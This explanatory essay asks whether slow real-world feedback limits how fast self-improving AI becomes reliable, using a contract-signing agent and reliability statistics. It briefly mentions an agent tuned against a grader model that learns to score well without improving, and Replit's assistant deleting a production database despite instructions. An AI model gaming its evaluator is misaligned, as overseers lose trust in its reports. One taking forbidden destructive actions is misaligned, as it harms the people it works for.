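# Does slow real-world feedback limit how fast self-improving AI can become reliable?

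## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to do part or all of the research that produces more capable AI. Forecasters disagree about how fast it could go. According to Transformer's article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, some expect AI to begin transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while others expect that to take five years, twenty, or longer.

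Part of that disagreement is about how long real-world results take to arrive. A programmer can learn in seconds whether code passes its tests, but a drug, a bridge or a business contract may take months or years to prove good or bad, even if a very fast machine made the decisions. The feedback delay is the calendar time between an AI system's action and the moment its real result can be known. The question is whether this delay limits how fast self-improving AI can become reliable, or whether parallel deployment, simulation, quick substitute measures and better learning methods get around it.

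The answer matters for planning because the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to a 2026 statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories, who include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that automation.

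### Self-improvement, takeoff and the software intelligence explosion

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study by the research organisation Forethought, applies the term "self-improvement" to cases where humans still do almost all of the research as well as to cases where AI does all of it. The term covers an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new successor, and it applies even if the gains fizzle out. Saying that recursive self-improvement has begun therefore implies little about its speed. Speed depends heavily on the generation time, which is the time from one system to the successor it helped to build.

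Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, though the word can also mean the speed of that change. A takeoff that needed new chip factories would have to wait for them to be built. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine a takeoff that doesn't need them. AI systems improve the architecture, training methods, data and supporting code of their successors, the successors do the same work better, and progress accelerates even if computing hardware grows slowly or not at all. Eth and Davidson find it plausible that this loop would produce dramatically more advanced systems within months. The two major obstacles they consider are the limited computing power available for experiments and the months that training a new system can take. Both arise inside the data centre, whereas the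 feedback delay for most kinds of work arises outside it.

### From Good to the present dispute

The original idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good concluded that such a machine could design still better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). The best-known statement of the objection that such a machine would have to wait for real-world results is *Thinkism* (2008), by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, published on The Technium. "Thinkism" is Kelly's word for the belief that thought alone can solve problems. He imagined the world recognising a smarter-than-human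 AI on 12 February 2045 and argued that "not much" would happen the next day. Experiments on living things "take calendar time", and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly thought simulation would help only partly, because someone has to check it against the real thing, which runs at its own pace.

Kelly was arguing against a singularity that arrives overnight, and he granted that AI would speed up science. His essay makes a strong argument against a takeoff of one day, but a weaker one against a takeoff of several months, which leaves time for the shorter kinds of experiment. Forecasters today disagree about how long takeoff would last, with estimates ranging from months to decades. Kelly was also writing about discovery, such as finding out why cells age. Whether a system makes few enough mistakes at a known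 job is a narrower question that can be studied quantitatively.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI can become good at most tasks only by practising them in the real world, so laborious deployment will determine how fast it improves. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), replies that automated researchers will invent learning methods that need far less experience, and that data shortages will slow the explosion without stopping it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, see speed limits at every stage between a new method and its use across the economy. According to Transformer, both camps mostly accept that experiments which must run one after another will still take time, but they disagree about how much real-world experience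 an AI needs in order to learn.

### The contract agent

The numbers from here on refer to one example. A company authorizes an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools with little supervision) to negotiate and sign supply contracts. The agent finishes each contract in about ten minutes. It occasionally makes a serious mistake, such as agreeing to a clause that leaves the company without a part it needs, and nobody can see the mistake until the delivery date.

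| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback delay | 90 days | Time from signature to the day a serious mistake shows |
| Present failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | Serious mistakes per contract |
| Target failure rate | At most 1 in 10,000 | What the company wants to show |
| Confidence | 95% | The test passes an agent that is worse than the target at most 5 times in 100 |

If the agent signs a contract on 1 January, the company learns on 1 April whether the contract was sound. If engineers made the agent a thousand times faster, a ten-minute negotiation would take less than a second, but the company would still wait 90 days after signing to learn the result.

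Real mistakes would surface at different times, some with the first invoice and others in a lawsuit years later, but assuming a single delay keeps the arithmetic simple. The target is lenient by the standards of safety engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, though a flight hour and a contract are only loosely comparable.

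### The argument for a cap

Those who think the feedback delay caps the pace of improvement rely, more or less openly, on an argument of this form:

1. An AI system's reliability at a task is learned, and shown, from the real results of doing that task.
2. Some real results arrive only after a certain amount of calendar time.
3. Faster thinking does not shorten that time.
4. Therefore, where results are slow, improvement beyond the pace of the results is either unproven or misdirected.

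Suppose an automated engineer revises the contract agent every week. The revisions may already have cut the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, but the improvement is unproven if nobody can tell yet. The engineer's effort is misdirected if it has tuned the agent against a grader model, a second AI that scores draft contracts, and the agent has learned to write contracts that score well but go wrong as often as before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed's title refers to the same danger. Reed argues that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to be approaching superintelligence.

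The calendar premises are hard to dispute, but the word "some" limits their scope. Much of software engineering and a good part of AI research give fast results. Davidson points out that an AI company automating its own research can directly study what goes wrong in the real setting. A software intelligence explosion might therefore make a lot of progress using quick results before the contract agent reached its first delivery date. If the cap exists, it applies most directly to reliability at tasks with slow results, and it applies to AI research only to the extent that the research depends on such tasks. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster model improvement from effects on the wider economy, but it also counts deployment among the ways developers learn a model's strengths and limits, so the two are not fully separate.

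Most of the dispute is about the words "learned, and shown". To show that the contract agent meets its target, the company needs either real results or a substitute it has good reason to trust. Learning depends less on new results. A new purchasing employee who has read about other people's disasters avoids many bad clauses on the first day, and an AI can likewise learn from old contracts whose outcomes are already known. Faster thinking cannot shorten a 90-day wait, but that doesn't settle how many such waits a better learner would need.

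In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan conceded that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count against the speed limit he argues for, as would truly convincing simulations. Either would weaken the claim that reliability is learned from real results, though neither would shorten the wait for a real result such as a delivery.

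### Slow results, few results, and results that do not exist yet

People who speak of a "data bottleneck" often conflate three claims. It is important to distinguish them because a solution to the problem described by one may not help with another.

One claim is about the delay before results arrive. If a thousand copies of the contract agent sign 10,000 contracts today, the company will have no results until day 90, when it will have all 10,000. Running more copies doesn't shorten the wait. The company could learn sooner only from an earlier sign that predicts the outcome.

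A claim about volume, by contrast, concerns how few results there are. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 contracts, a company that uses it to sign 100 a month will see one such mistake every ten months on average. That gives the agent little to learn from, even if each mistake came to light at once. More copies and more customers help, as does better sample efficiency, which means needing less data or experience to reach a given skill. The obstacles to collecting more results are partly social. Cotra, summarising the speed-limit view in the conversation with Narayanan, mentions that people may be reluctant to be test subjects while a system's bugs are being fixed. Narayanan adds that the seriousness of errors separates the jobs where agents work well from those where they do not. A company that knows its agent fails once in a thousand contracts may decline to use it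 for a large number of them just to collect evidence.

A further problem is existence, because some of the information may not exist anywhere until the system is in use. Once suppliers realise that software is signing for the buyer, they may start looking for wording that the software accepts but a human buyer would have refused. No archive of contracts between humans contains that behaviour. Reed makes the general point about markets, where many people show that something is good by revealing their preferences through what they do. A simulator cannot supply preferences that nobody has yet revealed, and even an enormous gain in sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. Reed calls this part of the case speculative, and it is unclear how widely it applies, since much of a purchasing agent's work will resemble what purchasing departments have always done. Where it does apply,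 the remedy is to deploy the system, perhaps early and on a small scale, after which the company has a problem of delay and volume.

Davidson divides training data differently, into quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity corresponds to volume. Coverage is close to existence, but data missing from an AI company's files can still exist in the world, in the daily routine of people who do the job. None of the three corresponds to delay. A data set could be large, high-quality and broad and still contain no outcome for any contract from the last 90 days.

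### Capable, reliable, and known to be reliable

Capability means how hard a task a system can sometimes do, and reliability means how rarely it fails at a stated kind of task under real conditions. An agent that once negotiated an excellent agreement with forty suppliers has shown capability, but the company still does not know how often it will get a simple order for screws wrong. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's AI coding assistant, which could clearly write and run software, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, though in that case the damage showed quickly.

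The same researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. The models are older than those of late 2026, so the gap may have changed since. Benchmark tasks give their results almost immediately, so slow feedback cannot explain why reliability lagged.

Their notion of reliability is broader than a failure rate. It includes consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success, with safety scored separately. They measure outcome consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's probability of success. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect 1, just like an agent that always succeeds, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. If every contract were equally risky, the tenfold drop in failures that the company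 cares about would raise the contract agent's score only from about 0.996 today to about 0.9996 at its target.

A system can also be reliable without anyone knowing it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a claim of reliability only when it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. For the contract agent, failure is a serious mistake that shows by day 90. The conditions would name the goods, the suppliers and the size of contract, and the evidence would be contracts whose delivery dates have passed. If the agent's failure rate reached 1 in 10,000 this morning, the agent is already reliable, but the company cannot know this from real results for at least 90 days.

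Self-improvement makes this harder because the evidence directly applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. Pan and colleagues recommend that when developers change the model, its instructions or its tools, they retest whatever the change affects, and that updates a system makes to itself be treated the same way. Suppose the generation time is 30 days, so the company installs version 1 on day 0, version 2 on day 30 and version 4 on day 90. When the first results for version 1 arrive on day 90, that version has been out of service for two months. The results are still useful because version 4 may have the same faults, which an engineer can now correct. But they are weak evidence that version 4 meets the target, unless someone can show that the changes since version 1 did not affect the relevant behaviour.

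A learning round is one cycle of deploying a version, waiting for its real results, and correcting the failures they show. For the contract agent, a round lasts at least 90 days, however short the generation time becomes. It lasts longer if the company must keep one version in service to collect enough results. The number needed depends on the target and the confidence the company demands.

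## How much evidence a reliability target needs, and how long it takes to arrive

Suppose the contract agent has the same probability *p* of making a serious mistake on each contract, independently of the others. The chance that it makes no serious mistakes on *n* contracts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The simplest test is to let the agent sign *n* contracts and accept it only if it makes no serious mistakes. An agent worse than the target should pass at most 5% of the time, so the company sets *p* to the target rate and solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*.

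Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is close to −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 contracts, and the rule gives 30,000.

If the agent signs 1,000 contracts a day, it needs 30 days to sign them all. The last contract reaches its delivery date 90 days later, so the company has its answer on day 120. In general, the wait is 3/(*pr*) + *d* days, where *r* is the number of contracts signed per day and *d* is the feedback delay in days.

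| Target failure rate | Contracts needed, all sound | Days to sign them | Day of the last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 | 120 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 | 390 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,000 | 3,090 (about 8½ years) |

At this signing rate, feedback delay and the time needed to collect enough cases each make up half the wait for a target of 1 in 30,000. Most of the wait is feedback delay for laxer targets, so signing faster hardly helps, but for stricter targets most of it is the time spent collecting cases.

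Flight software has an extremely strict reliability target. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. A tester would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Similar arithmetic produces the enormous mileages cited in debates about driverless cars.

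Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked at systems that run rarely in use but take little time to run in a test. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They warned against relying on this, partly because the tester must also find out whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than producing it. The contract agent, for example, negotiates a contract in ten minutes, but the company needs nearly 13,000 times as long to learn whether the contract was sound.

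### Why the agent must be much better than its target

An agent with a true failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 contracts makes three serious mistakes on average in 30,000 contracts, so it will probably fail the test. The same formula gives the chance of passing for any true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Mistakes expected in 30,000 contracts | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the present rate) | 30 | Practically zero |
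| 1 in 10,000 (the target) | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

To have a good chance of passing, the agent must therefore reach a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. Meeting the target takes a tenfold improvement on the present rate, but showing this way that the agent has met it takes closer to a hundredfold. Forecasters will be too optimistic if they assume the company can confirm the target as soon as the agent reaches it.

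The company can allow one mistake if it tests about 47,400 contracts instead of 30,000, with the last result arriving around day 137. An agent that fails once in 100,000 contracts then passes 92% of the time, and one that fails once in 50,000 passes 75% of the time. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the general form of this calculation to accept or reject agents that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work. Their formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate for any number of observed failures, and with no failures it reduces to the rule above. They avoid the more familiar bell-curve approximation because it is badly wrong for very rare failures.

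A test can show that an agent is unreliable sooner than it can show that it is reliable. If the agent still fails once in 1,000 contracts, it makes one serious mistake a day on average, and the company will very probably see the first within three days of the earliest delivery date. But by then the agent has signed all 30,000 contracts, and about 30 of them contain serious mistakes. A long feedback delay therefore makes the test more expensive as well as slower, which is a reason to start with a small number of contracts even though this lengthens the test.

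### When 30,000 contracts are worth less than they seem

The calculation treats every contract as a separate piece of evidence. If the agent copies the same clause into a thousand contracts, their outcomes may all depend on whether that one clause is sound. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe such clustering with a second number, λ, which is the probability that a failure is followed at once by another failure. The chance of *n* clean results then becomes

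(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*p* / (1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals *p*, the cases are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When λ is larger than *p*, failures come in runs separated by long stretches without any, and the whole test may fall within one of those stretches. For rare failures, this clustering multiplies the number of cases needed by roughly 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and an agent exactly at the target passes the 30,000-contract test 74% of the time instead of 5%, as often as an agent ten times better whose failures are independent. The company would need about 300,000 contracts to bring the pass rate for an agent at the target back down to 5%.

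GS and colleagues make their trials independent by resetting a simulator to a fresh random state before each one. A company can't do that with its suppliers. It can spread the test over many suppliers, goods and types of clause, but a strike or a jump in prices may still affect hundreds of contracts at once.

The cases in the test may also differ from those the agent meets later. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7%. A larger sample with the same mix would not have corrected either tester's result.

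The mix matters even more when failure rates are very low. Suppose the contract agent fails once in 50,000 repeat orders but once in 1,000 custom orders. If custom orders make up 1% of the test, the agent appears to fail about once in 34,000 contracts and comfortably meets its target. If managers then trust it with harder work and custom orders rise to 20%, the same agent fails about once in 4,600. Pan and colleagues also recommend tying any reported failure rate to a versioned description of the measurement, because the rate depends partly on how the evaluators designed the test.

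In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too strong. For a company with no other evidence about its agent, 30,000 contracts is therefore best understood as the minimum that a test without failures would require.

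### What earlier versions can contribute

Results for one version are only weak evidence about its successors, so the count starts again when the company replaces the agent. If the company releases a new version every 30 days, the last of version 1's 30,000 results arrives on day 120, as version 5 enters service.

A correction can introduce a new fault, so we can't assume that version 5 is better just because engineers have been correcting faults all along. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad correction can do. The only way they saw to gain high confidence that a correction had added no new fault was to run the corrected software for a long time and see no failure arise from the correction.

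Even so, nobody would treat version 5 as a complete stranger. Bayesian statistics provides a way to include what the company already knows. The company begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses its belief before the test, and it updates this belief as results come in. In Littlewood and Strigini's model the prior has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and has roughly the same effect as a record of *a* failures in *b* hours of earlier use. After a further *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is

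((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ.

If an observer starts in complete ignorance and sees a system run for time *t*₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without failure, the observer should therefore expect only an even chance of a second thousand. Similarly, after 30,000 contracts without failure, the chance of another 30,000 is almost exactly even.

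A well-founded prior can shorten the test. Suppose we count contracts instead of hours, and inspection and experience with earlier versions justify *a* = 1 and *b* = 20,000. We would then be about 86% sure before the test that the agent meets its target, and another 10,000 clean contracts would make us 95% sure. That is a third of the contracts needed without the prior, so the agent can sign them in 10 days instead of 30. But the last result still takes 90 days to arrive, so the company finishes on day 100 instead of day 120, which shortens the wait by only a sixth.

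This approach is limited because someone has to justify the prior. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. To end the test with that belief, the assessor essentially has to hold it at the start. After three more decades of work on the problem, Strigini again concluded in 2025 that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence one could justify before it.

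A company could try to base its prior on the process that produces the versions. If that process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 95%, the company needs 18 successes in a row. With a new version every 30 days and overlapping tests, the result for version 18 arrives on day 630, even if every version passes. After that, the company could install new versions based on that record. But this assumes that each new version is the same kind of product as the earlier ones, which Littlewood and Strigini thought was likely to be false even for ordinary software. The assumption is particularly doubtful for recursive self-improvement, because the process that makes the versions is also changing.

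A more modest claim is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Regulators already accept such arguments. A new medical device can qualify for a simpler approval in the United States if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated what failure rate such a claim supports. If the old version's failure rate is known to be *p* and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, the expected failure rate of the new version before testing could be as high as 1 − *c*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *c* at 99%, that is about 1 in 100. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the new version is worse, in which case the calculation assumes it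 fails every time. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and quick checks would soon expose a version that bad.

They also show that even an assessor who is certain the new version is better should not simply use the old version's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one, because the conclusion after a clean test would be too optimistic. An improvement can make faults harder to detect, and a clean test is then weaker evidence about the new version. For example, a correction might turn an agent that fails once in 100 contracts, which the 30,000-contract test would almost certainly catch, into one that fails once in 20,000, which would pass that test 22% of the time.

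Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had taken their earlier article to set a fixed limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it changes with technology. For example, faster computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible, though the main doubt then became whether the test itself was trustworthy.

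### How reliable AI agents have been so far

Published tests of AI agents deal with failure rates far above 1 in 10,000. In the most detailed study, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability lagged behind accuracy. They applied 12 measures to models ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers kept only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers rephrased the instructions, changed the data format and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and used a separate language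 model to check for violations such as incorrect refunds.

Accuracy and reliability are only loosely connected in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent scores 0.77 for consistency, and an agent that gets 27.6% of tasks right scores 0.76. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, although they made small gains on τ-bench. The agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall but, on GAIA, not at recognising which tasks they will get wrong. The contract agent would need that ability to refer a doubtful clause to a human.

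The researchers designed these reliability measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise the scores. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that accuracy is broadly about how often agents fail, and reliability is about the nature of those failures. The company's target of 1 in 10,000 is a failure rate, so in their terms it is an accuracy target. They found that agents that fail less often are still nearly as erratic as before in when and how they fail. This doesn't show that failure rates are falling slowly.

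The study is also too small to measure very rare failures. Five attempts at 165 tasks make 825 runs. Even if an agent had succeeded in all of them, we could conclude from the rule of three only that its failure rate was below 1 in 275. The rule also assumes that runs are independent, and repeated attempts at the same task hardly are.

Other measurements from 2026 show a similar pattern. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that uses GPT-5 to operate a computer. Given ten attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), researchers made simulated online services fail at random. As they raised the failure probability from zero to 60% per call, the share of tasks that agents completed at least once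 in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they completed all three times fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, and still completed 56.5% of tasks all three times at the highest setting. Developers have released stronger agents since, so these percentages are probably out of date.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think high-stakes autonomous work needs accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, a range that includes the contract agent's target. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard to achieve as the one before. Even if they are right, the evidence becomes harder to collect with each cut, because confirming it takes ten times as many failure-free cases as confirming the one before.

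As a system becomes more reliable, it also produces fewer failures to learn from. If an agent handles 1,000 contracts a day, its engineers get one serious mistake a day to study when it fails once in 1,000 contracts, but only one every hundred days when it fails once in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini saw this pattern in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later corrections remove faults that rarely caused any. An AI that could find faults by inspecting the system before they cause failures would not face the same diminishing returns.

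### Feedback delays from seconds to decades

The contract agent's 90-day delay is somewhere in the middle of a very wide range. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed the slower end in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which asks what would limit an AI much more intelligent than any human. One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take years or decades.

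Amodei's main point is that scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so a project such as curing a cancer may have a minimum duration that no increase in intelligence can shorten. If a project needs *k* experiments in a row and each takes time *d*, it takes at least *k* × *d*. A more intelligent researcher can reduce *k* by choosing better experiments, but *d* stays the same unless someone finds a faster kind of experiment. Amodei expects this to happen too, and expects intelligence to make it possible to get around more of these obstacles over time. The essay's estimate for biology, which reflects both considerations, is that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. This tenfold acceleration is very large, but much smaller than the increase in thinking speed alone might suggest.

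The table below applies the same reasoning to learning rounds. The delays for work on cells, animals and people follow Amodei, and the others are rough estimates. The last column assumes that correcting the faults takes no time.

| Task | Time to the real result | Most learning rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof or running unit tests | Seconds to minutes | About 500,000 a year, at one minute each |
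| Small experiment in training an AI model | Hours to days | 365 a year, at one day each |
| Experiment on cell cultures | Days to weeks | 52 a year, at one week each |
| Supply contract in the running example | 90 days | 4 a year |
| Experiment on animals | Months or longer | 2 a year, at six months each |
| Clinical trial | Years | 1 every three years, at three years each |
| Testing whether a drug slows human ageing | Decades, unless an early sign can stand in for lifespan | 1 every 20 years, at 20 years each |

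If an AI became superhuman at programming through the fast rounds in the first two rows, it might still have had only a few chances to learn from its own contracts and none to learn from a drug trial.

The wait depends on the number of cases needed as well as the feedback delay. Amodei notes that trials go faster when a drug works very well, since a large effect is easy to see. But rare harms take many patients to rule out. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives only 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Doctors often discover rarer side effects only after approval, when many more people are taking the drug.

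## What running many copies at once can speed up

To test reliability, the company must first sign enough contracts, then wait 90 days for the last one to show its result. Because software is easy to copy, the company can shorten the signing period almost as much as it wants by running more copies of the contract agent. One copy working around the clock at ten minutes a contract signs 144 a day, so seven copies are enough for 1,000 a day, and about 700 are enough for 100,000.

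| Contracts signed per day | Copies needed | Last result, target of 1 in 10,000 | Last result, target of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | Day 120 | Day 3,090 |
| 10,000 | 70 | Day 93 | Day 390 |
| 100,000 | 695 | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,945 | Day 90 | Day 93 |

Running a hundred times as many copies shortens the test for the company's own target from 120 days to about 90, and adding more would not shorten it further. The test for the stricter target drops from eight and a half years to four months. The more forgiving test, which allows one mistake, needs 17,400 more contracts, but at this rate they add less than a quarter of a day.

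Few companies have 100,000 supply contracts to sign each day, so they are likely to run short of real cases before they run short of copies. An AI developer that serves thousands of purchasing departments and can pool their results is therefore much better placed than any one of its customers to learn from running many copies.

### Why learning takes several waits in a row

The test only confirms that the agent is good enough, so the company must first cut the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 contracts to about 1 in 100,000 to give the agent a good chance of passing. Suppose each learning round cuts the failure rate tenfold, engineers want about 30 serious mistakes to study in each round, and they correct the faults instantly.

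| Stage | Failure rate during the stage | Contracts needed | Length at 1,000 a day | Length at 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning round 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 120 days | 90 days |
| Learning round 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 390 days | 93 days |
| Final test | 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 120 days | 90 days |
| Total | | | 630 days | About 270 days |

Running many copies saves the company almost a year, mostly in the second round, when mistakes have become rare. But it can't bring the total below 270 days, because the second round starts from corrections based on the first round's results, and the final test must be run on the version the second round produces.

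The total depends heavily on the assumption that each round cuts the failure rate tenfold. If each round only halves the rate, a hundredfold improvement takes seven rounds, and the company needs 720 days including the final test. If one round achieves the whole improvement, it needs 180 days. Judging by the slow gains in the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, a tenfold cut based on 30 mistakes would be a good result for human engineers, though an automated engineer might do better.

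### What a delay costs a learner

Mathematicians have studied delayed feedback mainly through bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and sees only the result of the option it chose. They measure the learner's performance by its regret, which is how much worse it does in total than if it had used the best option from the beginning.

Parallel testing helps most when the company already knows what it wants to compare. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal et al., 2021) considers a learner that needs *m* results for each of *K* options when every result arrives *d* steps late. If the learner always picks the option that currently looks best, it may need *K*(*m* + *d*) steps, because it can take *d* steps to find out that an option is worse than it looked. If it uses all the options equally, it needs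 only about *Km* + *d* steps. A company comparing ten versions of a liability clause, with results that take 90 days to arrive, would therefore wait 90 days once if it used them all equally, but up to ten times if it always used the current favourite.

The cost of the delay depends heavily on whether the world stays the same while the learner waits. In a stable random setting, where each option has a fixed probability of failure, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that delay adds a limited amount:

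regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ*G*ᵢ.

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is than the best one, and *G*ᵢ is the largest number of results for option *i* outstanding at once. Suppose one standard clause fails in 1 contract in 1,000 and another in 1 in 10,000, so Δ is 0.0009 for the worse clause. At 1,000 contracts a day, at most 90,000 results are outstanding, and the delay causes at most 81 extra serious mistakes, whether the company operates for one year or ten. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) improved the delay term by a factor of about *K*, which would roughly halve that maximum for two clauses.

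Joulani and colleagues also analysed an adversarial setting, in which the results follow no fixed probabilities and an opponent could choose them. Their method there is to run many separate learners, each of which makes one decision and then does nothing until its result arrives. If *f*(*n*) is the regret of a learner that makes *n* decisions without delay, and *G* is the largest number of results outstanding, then

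regret with delay ≤ (*G* + 1) × *f*(*n* / (*G* + 1)).

For a typical learner, *f* grows with the square root of *n*, so the delay multiplies the regret by √(*G* + 1). With 90,000 results outstanding, the regret is 300 times as large. In the worst case, such as when suppliers change their tactics every 90 days, each result arrives just as it goes out of date.

Schlisselberg and colleagues give the sharper modern form, √(*KT*) + √*D*, where *T* is the number of decisions and *D* is the sum of all the delays, each counted in decisions. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The delay is now a separate term, but it keeps growing as long as the company operates. If the company signs *r* contracts a day for *t* days, each result arrives 90*r* contracts late, so *D* is 90*r* × *rt*. Dividing √*D* by the *rt* contracts signed gives an average loss from delay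 of √(90/*t*) per contract, which does not depend on the signing rate. Against opponents who adapt this fast, running more copies therefore does not reduce the average loss from delay, and the company must operate four times as long to halve it.

Real suppliers fall between these extremes. Most will not study the agent, but those who do have a reason to look for clauses it misjudges. The contract example is therefore close to the stable case for ordinary errors, such as a wrong quantity, and closer to the adversarial case for errors that someone profits from.

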